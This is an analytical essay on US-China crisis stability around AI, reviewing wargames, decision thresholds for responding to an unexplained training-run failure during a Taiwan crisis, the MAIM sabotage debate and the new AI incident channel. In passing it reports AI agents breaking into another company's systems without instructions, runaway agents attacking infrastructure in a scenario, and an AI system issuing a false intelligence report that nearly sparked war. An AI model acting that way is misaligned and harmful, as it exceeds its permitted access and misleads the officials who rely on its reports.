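Players who blamed someone other than China might also have moved forces toward China. They worried that China or another state would take advantage of the chaos, and asked for ways to deter that. A carrier sent to deter opportunism looks the same from Beijing as one sent to punish an attack, so Chinese leaders who knew they had done nothing would have to guess why it was there.

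Smith and colleagues do not count how many players favored each response, and many of the statements were conditional (if China did this, then it is an act of war). Both make this weaker evidence than a team deciding to mobilize. Of the 50 players in the four runs, 17 were current or former US officials and 33 were analysts. The last run had eleven officials and no analysts, while nine of the twelve players in the third run were junior analysts. Still, players in every run argued about who was responsible, so this concern does not seem to come from inexperience.

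With only four runs, something every group did may not be typical. If only half of all groups would do it, all four would still do it one time in sixteen. RAND also adjusted the scenario slightly between runs to sharpen the discussion, which is reasonable for collecting ideas but makes the runs harder to compare.

The players learn the truth after a week, which was a fair guess. OpenAI took nine days to realize that its own agents had probably broken into Hugging Face. It is less realistic that an expert tells the players for certain what happened. A real president might hear "probably" from one company and have to wait weeks for an outside investigation. The four runs also took place in 2025, before anyone had seen AI agents attack a company without instructions. People who played the first turn today would probably suspect a runaway AI sooner, and perhaps suspect China a little less.

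Players in the second turn still wanted to know who had built or owned the agents, and whether the attack was accidental or deliberate. Much of that information would have to come from private companies, because the US government cannot see most of what AI systems do on other people's networks. In all four runs, players also wished they had a back channel to Beijing about runaway AI, which they thought would be hard to set up during a crisis. In September 2026, more than a year after these runs, the US and Chinese governments agreed to create an AI incident channel.

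### Whether uncertainty makes officials slower or bolder

Robot Insurgency suggests that uncertainty can make officials more aggressive. The players said not knowing whether more attacks were coming would push them toward stronger and more disruptive measures. Uncertainty seems to have had the opposite effect in another set of simulated cyberattacks, described in a report that The Republic of Agora (2025) republished. Players who were unsure whether a government was behind an attack responded more slowly and tentatively, and one described a need to "hurry up and wait".

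These findings fit together if the players were uncertain about different things. People hesitate when they don't know who attacked, because it is hard to choose a target for retaliation, but when they don't know what will happen next, waiting feels dangerous, so they shut down networks, raise alert levels and move forces. A president facing one failed training run would mostly be unsure who was responsible, and might wait for the engineers. If a second laboratory's cluster then stopped, the president would still not know who was responsible but would have much more reason to fear a third failure. More incidents could therefore change the response a good deal, even if they provided little evidence about the cause.

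The kind of AI involved would also affect what investigators could learn. RAND Europe, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Canadian institute Mila ran three sessions in which 15 to 20 senior officials played a cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. According to RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, the second turn introduced a rival model that was just as capable, had few safeguards, and was open-weight, meaning anyone could download and run it. The officials lost the leverage they had in the first turn, and they would probably have lost evidence too. A company that runs its own model can search its records for an attacker, as OpenAI did in July 2026, but the developer of a downloaded model may have no record of what people do with it.

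### A claim of AGI in Two Moonshots

In RAND's other published exercise, the players had to judge a breakthrough rather than an attack. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarizes six runs. In the first turn, American intelligence reported that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to build AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company said it had crossed a performance threshold that amounted to AGI and asked the government for direct support.

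The players realized they needed to know whether these technical claims were true. China's timetable implied a claim about what was possible, and the company made an explicit claim to support its request. The company also had an obvious motive to exaggerate, since it wanted something from the people it was trying to convince. Officials faced a milder version of this problem with GPT-6 Astra.

Players disagreed about policy because they disagreed about what AGI would do. Those who thought the first country to build it would gain a lasting lead favored a more aggressive American response, carried out faster than the government's normal procedures allow. They also gave more serious consideration to measures that might help American AI but make a crisis with China harder to control. Players who worried more about the safety of AGI were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange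 for an understanding with Beijing. How much time players thought they had depended partly on how they defined AGI.

This fits Karl Mueller's argument that beliefs about AGI can affect stability even when they are false. But Two Moonshots cannot establish that the belief caused the aggressive choices, because nobody assigned beliefs to the players at random. Players who already favored confronting China might have adopted the idea of a decisive lead because it supported that policy. A useful follow-up would give half the players a short paper arguing, as CNAS does, that AGI brings no automatic dominance, and then compare their recommendations with those of the other half.

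All six groups of players advised an American president. They could discuss how Beijing might react to an American crash program, but no one played China's leaders and had to decide how to respond. The groups' choices therefore cannot show whether an American claim of AGI would push a Chinese leader to act over Taiwan.

### An AI agent as Beijing in Red Kraken

On July 21, 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran a simulated Taiwan crisis for members of Congress. A bipartisan group from two House committees played Washington, and an AI agent called Red Kraken played Beijing. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, the organizers trained the agent on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations.

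Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* describes a scenario that began in the summer of 2027 with the largest PLA exercise yet around Taiwan. The briefing left the players unsure whether China was applying pressure, imposing a de facto blockade, or preparing to invade. Then they heard that American intelligence suspected Chinese hackers of targeting the ports, railways and airports that US forces would need. Some attacks caused immediate trouble, while others seemed meant to preserve access for later. The players had to decide what to defend first and whether moving American forces would deter China or make matters worse.

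Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets. Five were ordinary parts of the transport system, such as ports and freight rail, and five involved AI or information, such as the software that plans cargo routes. A side won a target if it had three more tokens there than its opponent.

| Move | What the Americans did | What Red Kraken did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Spread their defenses over transport and AI targets | Concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for about three to five days |
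| 2 | Protected major transport hubs but left important commercial services exposed | Attacked the ports again, along with logistics software and the technology companies that connect shippers with the military |
| 3 | Kept defending a broad range of targets | Went after undefended AI logistics software and the data it relied on |

CSIS concluded that China could gain more from delay and doubt than from permanent damage. Closing a port for three days holds up troops and ammunition, and it occupies senior officials just when they are trying to work out whether China is signaling, preparing for war or already attacking. That seems right, and it suggests adding disabled American ports to the list of signs that separate training from mobilization. Because a drill does not require disabling them, confirmation that China had done so would be strong evidence that the ships off Taiwan were there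 for more than practice, although investigators might need longer to confirm it than the disruption lasted.

The last move comes closest to an unexplained AI failure. Red Kraken switched from trying to break things to corrupting the information that the software used to forecast demand and schedule cargo. Officials facing such an attack might see only late trains and missing containers, and blame a bad update. Iranian engineers made that kind of mistake for months while Stuxnet was breaking their centrifuges.

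The rules explain part of the American team's difficulty. Suppose, for illustration, that each side has 20 tokens and the Americans put two on each of the ten targets. An attacker who can see this puts five tokens on each of four targets and wins all four. If the Americans concentrate their tokens, they leave other targets even weaker. At least one target must have two tokens or fewer, so no arrangement keeps the attacker out completely. Red Kraken responded to each American move, so it would have done well against almost any team. Real hackers also search for weak points before they attack, so they do have some of this advantage, but the exercise is poor evidence of how large it is.

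There are also reasons to be careful about using an AI program to play Beijing. Red Kraken was trained on documented operations that somebody had detected and attributed to China. It may have learned little about the operations that stayed hidden, which would matter most in a crisis about an unexplained failure. It was also trained on CSIS's own studies of cyber strategy, so it probably behaved partly as American analysts expect China to behave. And a single program has no rival ministries, frightened subordinates or commanders acting without permission. A team that practices against it may conclude that the real Chinese government is just as well coordinated.

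CSIS ran this exercise once. Because reporters had to leave the room so that the lawmakers could speak freely, the public relies mainly on the organizers' account of what happened. CSIS had an interest in the conclusions, since it used the results to argue for particular bills and for more exercises with AI agents, but the conclusions may still be correct.

### Forty-three games of Intelligence Rising

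Intelligence Rising is an older game with a much longer record. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024. Players form at least four teams, usually the US and Chinese governments and two or more technology companies. Each turn, the teams choose their policies and research without knowing the others' choices, and they can keep their actions secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice. The teams are racing toward "radically transformative AI", which would change society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did.

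In these games, espionage was common, and most teams behaved better in public than in secret. A company might sign a treaty to stop dangerous research and then continue the research. In quite a few games, the side losing the race attacked the side that was ahead to stop it from finishing. For example, China and Tencent might learn that Alphabet was close to success and launch a joint cyber operation to halt the project or steal it. This is close to what *Superintelligence Strategy* predicted in 2025 and called MAIM. The facilitators say that playing the game made them considerably more worried that fears over AI could cause a war.

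Taiwan came up often but usually did not determine how a game ended. When teams used military force before the final stage, they mostly did so over Taiwan, and this could disrupt the chip supply. Such disruptions slowed AI development without stopping it and made the game world less stable. This somewhat supports the argument that cutting off Taiwan's factories would do little to clusters already running in America, although the facilitators built their own assumptions about chips into their decisions.

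The attacks on the leader also deserve some skepticism, because a game has to end. The designers gave each team victory conditions, and a team about to lose on the last turn has no future to protect. Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention hasty agreements that collapsed into cyber or military conflict in the closing minutes. Real governments don't have a known last turn and would have to live with the consequences of sabotage for years, so they have a reason for restraint that the players lacked.

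The findings also depend heavily on three facilitators, who helped design the game, ran it, decided what happened when players did something unexpected, and then wrote the paper with a colleague who was not a facilitator. They filled in a standard record for only 17 of the 43 games, so much of the analysis relies on memory. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of this. Their phrase "quite a few games" is probably about as precise as the evidence allows.

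Probably few of the people who played China knew it well. Twenty-one of the games took place in Britain, seven in the United States, seven in other countries and eight entirely online, with no in-person games in China. Players came mostly through social circles interested in AI risk, and in at least 39 games some of them had expert knowledge of AI or were training for work in the field. The facilitators noticed that even Americans had trouble switching between playing a Democratic president and a Republican one, and players who struggle with that are unlikely to portray Xi Jinping convincingly.

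### When AI gives the advice or fires the weapon

Some exercises use AI as an adviser or a weapon, which raises different problems from an unexplained failure. In a simulated Taiwan Strait conflict in December 2024, George Mason University's National Security Institute compared a human National Security Council with an AI one. The AI council gave long lists of recommendations that covered almost every aspect of the crisis, including evacuations and counterpropaganda that the humans had not considered. The humans concentrated on large decisions about what seemed most urgent, according to the institute's *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024). A president might well want both kinds of advice. But just after an unexplained failure, an adviser who lists every possible connection between the computers and the ships could make a weak suspicion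 look well researched.

Games associated with Stanford University's Hoover Institution are closer to the crisis imagined here, because in them an AI-enabled weapon malfunctions during a confrontation over Taiwan. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared the choices of 214 national security experts and of language models in the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices broadly matched the experts' but could be more aggressive, and changes in the scenario affected them significantly. This is another reason not to use an AI agent's decisions to predict what people would do.

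A weapon that misfires at sea is also easier to explain than a training run that stops. The weapon's owner soon knows whose it was and has to persuade the other side that the misfire was an accident. If a training run failed in Texas, the Americans would first have to satisfy themselves that the failure was accidental.

The US Army has practiced for attacks too fast for people to handle. In its AI Table Top Exercise 2.0, set in 2027, a crisis in the Indo-Pacific had become a cyber war against American military networks, and the enemy's AI kept adapting to the Army's defenses. US Cyber Command and executives from 14 technology companies took part. Afterward, Brandon Pugh, the Army secretary's principal cyber adviser, suggested that the Army might accept less human involvement during such an attack than in peacetime, Breaking Defense reported. If so, some responses to a suspected attack could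 begin before a president had considered whether the attack was real.

### The exercise that nobody has published

None of these simulations combines a claimed AI breakthrough, an unexplained failure and a PLA exercise around Taiwan. Governments may well have rehearsed a similar scenario in secret. The table shows which parts each of the main simulations covered.

| Exercise | AI event | Military event | Was the cause unclear? | Runs | Who played China |
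|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | AI agents attack vehicles, robots, power and water | None in the outline; players raised Taiwan themselves | Yes, until the second turn | 4 | Nobody |
| Two Moonshots | A Chinese AGI program and an American company's AGI claim | None in the summary | There was no failure to explain, but the claims were unproven | 6 | Nobody |
| FlowGPT sessions | Criminals misuse an AI model | None in the summary | No | 3 | Nobody |
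| Red Kraken | Cyberattacks, some of them on AI software | Large PLA exercise | The purpose of the exercise was unclear; intelligence suspected China of the attacks | 1 | An AI agent |
| Intelligence Rising | Race to build transformative AI | Sometimes, if players chose to use force | Sometimes, because teams could act in secret | 43 | Human players, mostly outside China |
| Azure Dragon | None | Nuclear conflict between the United States and China | Not the subject | 1, plus AI simulations | Human players |

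Written scenarios have combined more elements of an AI and Taiwan crisis than the games have. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo, Lifland and three colleagues, describes a race between an American AI company and a Chinese one. China steals the American company's model, the president approves cyberattacks on the Chinese project in return, and both countries move military forces around Taiwan. The scenario usefully illustrates how an AI dispute and a military one could make each other worse. But the writers decided what its characters did, so it is not evidence about how officials behave. They describe the timing as roughly their mode, the single most likely course of events, and say that their median dates for AGI were somewhat later. Even if a long scenario is more likely than any other scenario as detailed, it can still be very unlikely to come true in detail.

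A better exercise could start with the failed training run and vary whether the PLA is exercising around Taiwan, whether the engineers find a plausible fault within 12 hours, and whether a Chinese company claims the same day to have built AGI. Each condition would apply in half of the sessions, making eight versions of the crisis. If the organizers assigned these versions to groups at random, they could measure how much each condition changed the players' decisions, which none of RAND's published exercises was designed to do.

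The organizers would need a fairly large number of groups. For example, a training failure alone might lead 20 percent of groups to put American forces on alert, and adding a Chinese exercise might raise this to 50 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, the organizers would need nearly 40 groups with the exercise and as many without it. With ten groups for each of the eight versions, the same 80 groups could test all three ingredients at once. That is more than the 52 runs RAND had held by late 2025, but fewer than the hundreds it reports now. Detecting smaller effects, or the effects of combining ingredients, would take many more groups.

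The organizers should pick the true cause at random, with accidents far more likely than sabotage. They should tell the players that the choice was random but not reveal the odds. Otherwise the players will assume somebody wrote an attack into the script. The facilitator shouldn't know the cause either, because their tone could give it away.

Each player should privately write down the probability of sabotage three times: after hearing of the failure, after hearing of the Chinese drills, and after reading a second agency's warning that relies on the same drills. If estimates rise at the last step, the players are counting the drills twice. A session with a dozen players would produce far more data this way than from one group decision, as long as everyone answered before the discussion began.

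The teams playing Washington, Beijing and Taipei need separate rooms, and each should have only the information its government would really have. Each team would see what the others did, but not why. The organizers could then find out whether an American alert that seemed purely defensive to one team looked like preparation for war to another.

The hardest part would be finding people to play China's leaders. Retired Chinese officials and scholars would be the best choice, but they may be unwilling or unable to speak frankly in front of Americans. Chinese institutions could run the same exercise among themselves and exchange the results. Failing that, foreign specialists who read Chinese military writing could play the part in some sessions and an AI agent in others. If the two behaved very differently, readers would have reason not to trust either very far.

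Most sessions should end before anyone learns the true cause. In Robot Insurgency, players could revise their advice after a week, once they knew who was responsible. A president with ships off Taiwan and an unresponsive computing cluster in Texas might have to choose a response on the first evening. Sessions would reveal more about that choice if players had to make it without expecting to learn the cause in the next turn.

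## Responding before the cause is known

By the second evening of the imagined drills, an AI cluster in Texas has stopped twice, Chinese ships are off Taiwan, and the president's adviser puts the chance of sabotage at 19 percent. Engineers may need days to find the cause, and investigators may need weeks to determine who was responsible, but the president has to choose a response that night. Some responses make sense whatever the cause, but others would be disastrous if the cause were a faulty processor.

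### Seven choices on the first evening

The table shows the choices from Washington's side. Leaders in Beijing would have much the same list if one of their own clusters failed.

| Choice | Cost if it was an accident | Cost if it was an attack | Can leaders undo it? | How it might look from Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Almost none | The attacker may strike again | Yes, except for the lost time | Calm, or unaware |
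| Investigate | Idle computers for hours or days | Small, if other sites are safe meanwhile | Yes | Normal, unless leaks suggest a search for a culprit |
| Protect other sites | Lost work and some expense | The intruder may realize that somebody has noticed | Yes, within a day or so | Mostly defensive |
| Raise military readiness | Money, tired crews, perhaps a Chinese alert in reply | The alert may speed up a clash | Partly, because China may already have reacted | Possible preparation for war |
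| Ask Beijing privately | Embarrassment, and a weakness revealed | The attacker learns what the Americans know, and may lie | No, but few people need know | A sincere question, an accusation or a trick |
| Accuse China publicly | A false charge and lost credibility | Investigators may have to reveal how they know | Barely | A pretext for something worse |
| Retaliate | An unprovoked attack on a nuclear power | Escalation, though it may discourage another attack | No | The start of a conflict |

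Officials can protect other laboratories while they investigate. Most of the protective steps are routine, such as changing passwords, cutting outside connections and copying logs, and Beijing might never notice them. But moving an important training run to an undisclosed site could look to Chinese analysts like the start of a secret project.

Raising military readiness is harder to judge, because the ships off Taiwan may be reason enough to do it. The president could ask whether an alert would be sensible if no cluster had failed. If so, the president should order one and tell Beijing that it is a response to the exercise. If not, a 19 percent chance of sabotage in Texas is a poor reason to order one, since putting bombers on alert would not protect the cluster.

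A government can call off an alert, but the other side will already have seen it. In October 1973, during the Arab-Israeli war, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev hinted that he might send troops to the Middle East. The United States put its forces on higher alert worldwide, intending Moscow to notice, and relaxed the alert within days. Viktor Israelyan, a Soviet diplomat who attended the Politburo's discussions, later wrote that some leaders wanted to mobilize in response but Brezhnev refused. An alert meant only as a precaution would be just as visible, and another leader might respond to it by mobilizing.

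A public accusation partly commits the president to retaliation, because voters and Congress will ask what comes next. It may also frighten Chinese leaders more than Americans expect. Al-Sayed (2026) points out in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* that the 2022 US nuclear policy review suggests the United States might use nuclear weapons in response to some non-nuclear attacks with strategic effects, possibly including cyberattacks. A Chinese official who had read the review could not safely dismiss an accusation of sabotage as rhetoric.

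### How sure leaders need to be before they act

A simple calculation shows how probable an attack has to be before a given response makes sense. Let *p* be the probability that the event was an attack. C_F is the harm done by a false alarm, which is acting when the cause was an accident. C_M is the harm done by a missed attack, which is failing to act when there was one. The calculation assigns zero harm to correct choices.

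- The expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × C_F.
- The expected cost of not acting is p × C_M.

Acting is better when p × C_M is larger than (1 − p) × C_F. Rearranging gives the threshold:

p > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

If a false alarm would be twice as harmful as a missed attack, the president should retaliate only when the probability of an attack is above 2/(2 + 1), or two thirds. The adviser's estimate of 19 percent is far below that, so the president should wait. But if the president counts the Chinese exercise twice and arrives at 70 percent, the United States would retaliate under the same rule, even though an accident was about four times as likely as an attack.

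The advice to wait does not depend on the adviser's 5 percent prior being exactly right. With the same evidence, the correct probability of sabotage would exceed two thirds only if the prior were above 31 percent, which would mean that sabotage caused nearly a third of serious training failures during a Taiwan crisis.

Each response has its own threshold, because its costs are different. The ratios below are illustrative.

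| Response | C_F compared with C_M | Threshold | Worth doing at 19%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect other sites | 1 to 19 | 5% | Yes |
| Ask Beijing privately | 1 to 9 | 10% | Yes |
| Raise military readiness because of the failure | 1 to 1 | 50% | No |
| Accuse China publicly | 3 to 2 | 60% | No |
| Retaliate | 2 to 1 | 67% | No |

C_M should include only the damage that acting would have prevented, not all the damage the attack did. Retaliation would not restart the cluster, and a president who holds back tonight can still retaliate next month with better evidence. The main harm from delay is that China, if guilty, might feel free to attack again in the meantime. If a false alarm would therefore be nine times as harmful as waiting when China is guilty, the threshold for retaliating tonight rises to 90 percent.

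The formula can help show why advisers disagree, even though nobody can precisely compare the harm of a war with China to that of a ruined training run. A president who wants to retaliate at a 19 percent chance of an attack is treating a missed attack as more than four times as bad as a false alarm (81 ÷ 19 = 4.3), and advisers can ask whether the president really believes that. Taiwanese leaders might reasonably accept such a ratio when judging the ships, since they could lose their country if they fail to recognize an invasion, but it is much harder to defend when the suspected target is a computing cluster in Texas.

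### When more evidence is worth the wait

Waiting for evidence is worthwhile if the evidence could change the decision and the delay would do no more harm than the mistake it might prevent. Suppose the president believes the chance of sabotage is 70 percent. If a missed attack does 1 unit of harm and a false alarm does 2, retaliating now has an expected harm of 0.3 × 2, or 0.6.

Suppose that by tomorrow the engineers would find an innocent cause for 70 percent of accidents, and would never mistake sabotage for an accident. If the president waits and retaliates only if they find no innocent cause, the chance of punishing China for an accident falls from 30 percent to 9 percent, and the expected harm falls from 0.6 to 0.18, a reduction of 0.42. But there is a 70 percent chance that waiting gives a real attacker an extra day. Dividing 0.42 by 0.7 gives 0.6, so waiting is better unless a day's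 delay would lose more than 60 percent of the benefit of acting at once.

Retaliation would seldom lose that much of its value if delayed a day, so even the president who counted the exercise twice should wait until tomorrow. But the president should immediately disconnect other clusters from an infected network, because an intruder might spread within the hour and the measure could easily lose that much of its value by tomorrow.

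The adviser who starts from 19 percent would be at about 44 percent after another day without an explanation. That is still below two thirds, so it could not justify retaliation. A second such day should raise the estimate more slowly, to less than the 72 percent that repeating the same calculation would give. The accidents still unsolved after a day of testing are mostly the difficult ones, such as a processor that gives wrong answers without reporting an error, and engineers are less likely to solve those on the second day.

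Time also lets officials check the evidence. In the spring of 2026, while American forces were fighting Iran, an AI system produced a false intelligence report that almost led to an American war with China, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). An alarming report on the first evening may be false, and it will look better supported than it is if several agencies repeat it.

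### The dispute over attacking AI projects

Some American strategists want the government to consider acting against a Chinese AI project before any sabotage has occurred. In August 2026, CNAS recommended that officials use a simulated crisis to work out when and how the United States might intervene to keep China from building AGI. The recommendation was only to study intervention, and the same list included diplomatic channels with China about AI. CNAS also warned that the stages before and after AGI might be hard to tell apart if its arrival is neither sudden nor visible. A realistic exercise would therefore have to make players decide without knowing how close China was. If a Chinese cluster failed a month after such an exercise, officials in Beijing might well suspect that the Americans had moved from studying intervention to carrying it out.

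The case for MAIM is that the threat of sabotage would discourage a bid for dominance in the first place. Delaney divides it into three claims and gives his own probability for each:

1. China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence (about 70 percent).
2. If so, China would sabotage American AI enough to delay it by at least six months (about 60 percent).
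3. If China did that, the United States would back down rather than risk a world war (about 60 percent).

Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25 percent chance that Chinese threats or sabotage would prevent the United States from building superintelligence alone. Delaney collects arguments on both sides but does not decide whether such a standoff would be good.

One of the strongest objections Delaney records is that MAIM has no clear red lines. Unlike a nuclear strike, which is a distinct event, a laboratory's computing power can grow in steps too small to provoke anyone. Delaney gives two replies. The first is that vague threats can deter, as when Russia holds back without knowing exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down its aircraft. The second is that a state could make its limits known by starting with minor sabotage, which would leave time to negotiate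 before anything worse happened.

Minor sabotage fails as a warning if the victim doesn't recognize it. Engineers at a large cluster see broken processors every day, so if a saboteur broke a few more as a warning, the president might never hear about it. American officials could also mistake an ordinary fault for a warning. During a Taiwan crisis, they might then search China's recent statements for the demand behind it.

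In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, objects to MAIM on broader grounds. He argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that intelligence about a rival's progress is unlikely to be good enough to justify starting a war. Both sides would watch each other with near paranoia, and with no obvious point at which to attack, they could easily misread what they saw. He also argues that nuclear deterrence in the Cold War depended on neither side being able to disarm the other with a first strike, whereas under MAIM both sides would constantly threaten a first strike.

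Mazarr proposes that the two governments formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, though he admits there is too little trust for promises to be enough. His main proposal is resilience, which includes dispersing AI sites, hardening them and keeping backups. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons, without trying to slow anyone's progress.

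Resilience would also give a president more time to think. If a laboratory could resume its work at another site within days, missing an attack would do less harm. If that harm were half what it was in the earlier example, and the harm from a false alarm were unchanged, the threshold for retaliation would rise from 67 to 80 percent. But dispersed and hidden sites are harder for China to watch. Delaney suggests that people who favor MAIM might want the opposite: remote data centers that a rival could sabotage without killing many people, and security loose enough to let the rival see inside. Looser security could help Beijing confirm that an American failure was real, but investigators would then often find a foreign intruder to blame, whatever had caused the failure.

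Mazarr's case depends partly on his expectation that AI will advance gradually and unevenly, with no single moment when one country pulls decisively ahead. He concedes that leaders who believed otherwise might act on that belief. But the critics have a much stronger argument about unexplained failures. Someone can believe that the threat of sabotage keeps the peace in normal times and still agree that nobody should carry out that threat at 19 percent.

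### From the first AI talks to the incident channel

The US and Chinese governments have discussed AI since 2023, and for most of that time they agreed only to keep talking.

| Date | What the two governments did |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in California to begin talks on AI |
| May 2024 | Delegations met once, in Geneva, and announced no further meeting |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons |
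| May 2026 | Trump and Xi told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks |
| September 2026 | Officials held a first AI dialogue during trade talks, and the leaders agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen |

The channel came out of trade negotiations. According to War on the Rocks, American officials proposed it when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described the AI dialogue held that week as part of the countries' economic and trade consultations.

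The U.S. and Chinese governments each described the agreed incident channel in a single sentence, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both. The White House wrote of "SI incidents", using Trump's preferred term, super intelligence, while the Chinese government wrote of "AI incidents". Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, soon added that such dialogue must not drift toward global governance.

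In early November, Bessent said that the two countries "are establishing" a direct channel, so it was evidently unfinished, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, both sides promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The article relied on the Chinese account because Washington had not yet published its own.

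Bessent then told CNBC that the leaders had agreed, more specifically, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. Xi's published remark was only that AI must always remain under human control, so the two governments may understand the promise differently. Human control also would not prevent a person from misreading a failed training run.

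On November 20, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He gave no details or dates, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. The Shenzhen meeting does not seem to have settled when the channel will open, so a president facing the imagined crisis in late November 2026 probably could not have used it.

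### What the governments have left undefined

Neither government has said publicly what would count as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was also unclear what each side would tell the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent getting into computers in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, also interviewed by VOA, thought the governments would focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

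Neither suggestion covers the stalled cluster in Texas, because both assume that an AI system has harmed someone and that its owner knows enough to warn the other country. In the Taiwan hypothetical, the AI system may itself have been harmed, and its owner doesn't know the cause. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, proposed a broader category that might cover this case: accidents or unexpected behavior during AI research. The rules should let either country report an event without knowing what caused it.

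It is also unclear who would answer. Triolo thinks the channel would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps at the countries' AI safety institutes or at new regulatory bodies. They could explain a training failure, but they would know little about the ships, and their counterparts might not be able to reach a president at night. Sisson says a message about nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly. An unexplained failure during a military exercise probably should too. The channel should connect offices rather than individuals, because individuals leave their posts. The American outages of November 2026, for example, ended with Trump replacing the White House cyber director, according to KJZZ.

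Governments also need a way to learn what happened inside a company. No US federal law requires AI developers to report safety incidents, according to the Slovenian newspaper Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, although some states have passed such laws. The accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September sets no deadlines for reporting and does not require companies to notify a regulator. A new federal task force is working on reporting procedures but has no regulatory powers. The main US agency for testing AI has an annual budget of $15 million, about a sixth of its British counterpart's.

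China's government has more power over its companies, but it divides that power among the internet regulator, the industry and science ministries, the planning commission and others. Many of the best technical experts work at institutes that cannot demand a company's internal logs. Officials on either side might therefore have no accurate information to send. In July 2026, for example, an American official could only have guessed about the Hugging Face break-in until OpenAI realized that its own agents were probably responsible. Al-Sayed argues that a channel is pointless unless governments regulate the companies. That goes a little too far, since an honest "we don't know" would help somewhat during a crisis, but a better-informed message would help much more.

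Neither government mentioned Taiwan in its sentence about the channel. In Shenzhen, Xi raised AI safety and Taiwan as separate subjects in the same meeting, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). If a data center in Taiwan failed during a Chinese exercise, Beijing might refuse to discuss it with Washington because it considers Taiwan an internal matter. It would almost certainly refuse to let Taipei join the channel. Taiwanese officials could then learn late, or from the press, that Washington and Beijing had been exchanging messages while Chinese ships surrounded the island. The United States could avoid this by telling Taipei, within the same hour, what it had told Beijing.

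Keeping AI and Taiwan separate can also send China conflicting messages. An engineer might write on the AI channel that the failure was probably a fault while an American admiral issues a stern warning on the military line. Chinese officials would have to guess which message reflected the president's view. A single White House official should approve both.

### When hotlines worked and when nobody answered

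The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 because communication during the Cuban missile crisis had been dangerously slow. The Americans had needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev. The new line carried typed text, which gave leaders time to think and translators time to translate accurately.

On June 8, 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, off the Egyptian coast. The United States sent aircraft toward the scene, and President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, what he knew about the attack and that the aircraft were only going to investigate. Without that message, Soviet commanders might have thought the United States was joining the war.

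In 1987 the two countries added Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which exchange notifications day and night, and in 2013 they began using them for cyber incidents. According to War on the Rocks, Barack Obama used the hotline on October 31, 2016, to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election. Al-Sayed sees the centers as a useful model but stresses the important difference that each government was reporting on its own weapons, so it already had the facts.

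American calls to China have gone less well, although the two countries have had a hotline between their leaders since 1998 and another between their defense ministries since 2008. On April 1, 2001, an American EP-3 spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed without permission on the Chinese island of Hainan. For hours, Chinese officials did not answer calls from American diplomats and commanders. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days.

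On February 4, 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Washington called it a spy craft, and Beijing said it was a weather balloon that had drifted off course. Immediately after the shootdown, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China declined, so the two defense chiefs did not talk while their governments disputed the balloon's purpose. China's defense ministry later said the United States had not created a proper atmosphere for a conversation.

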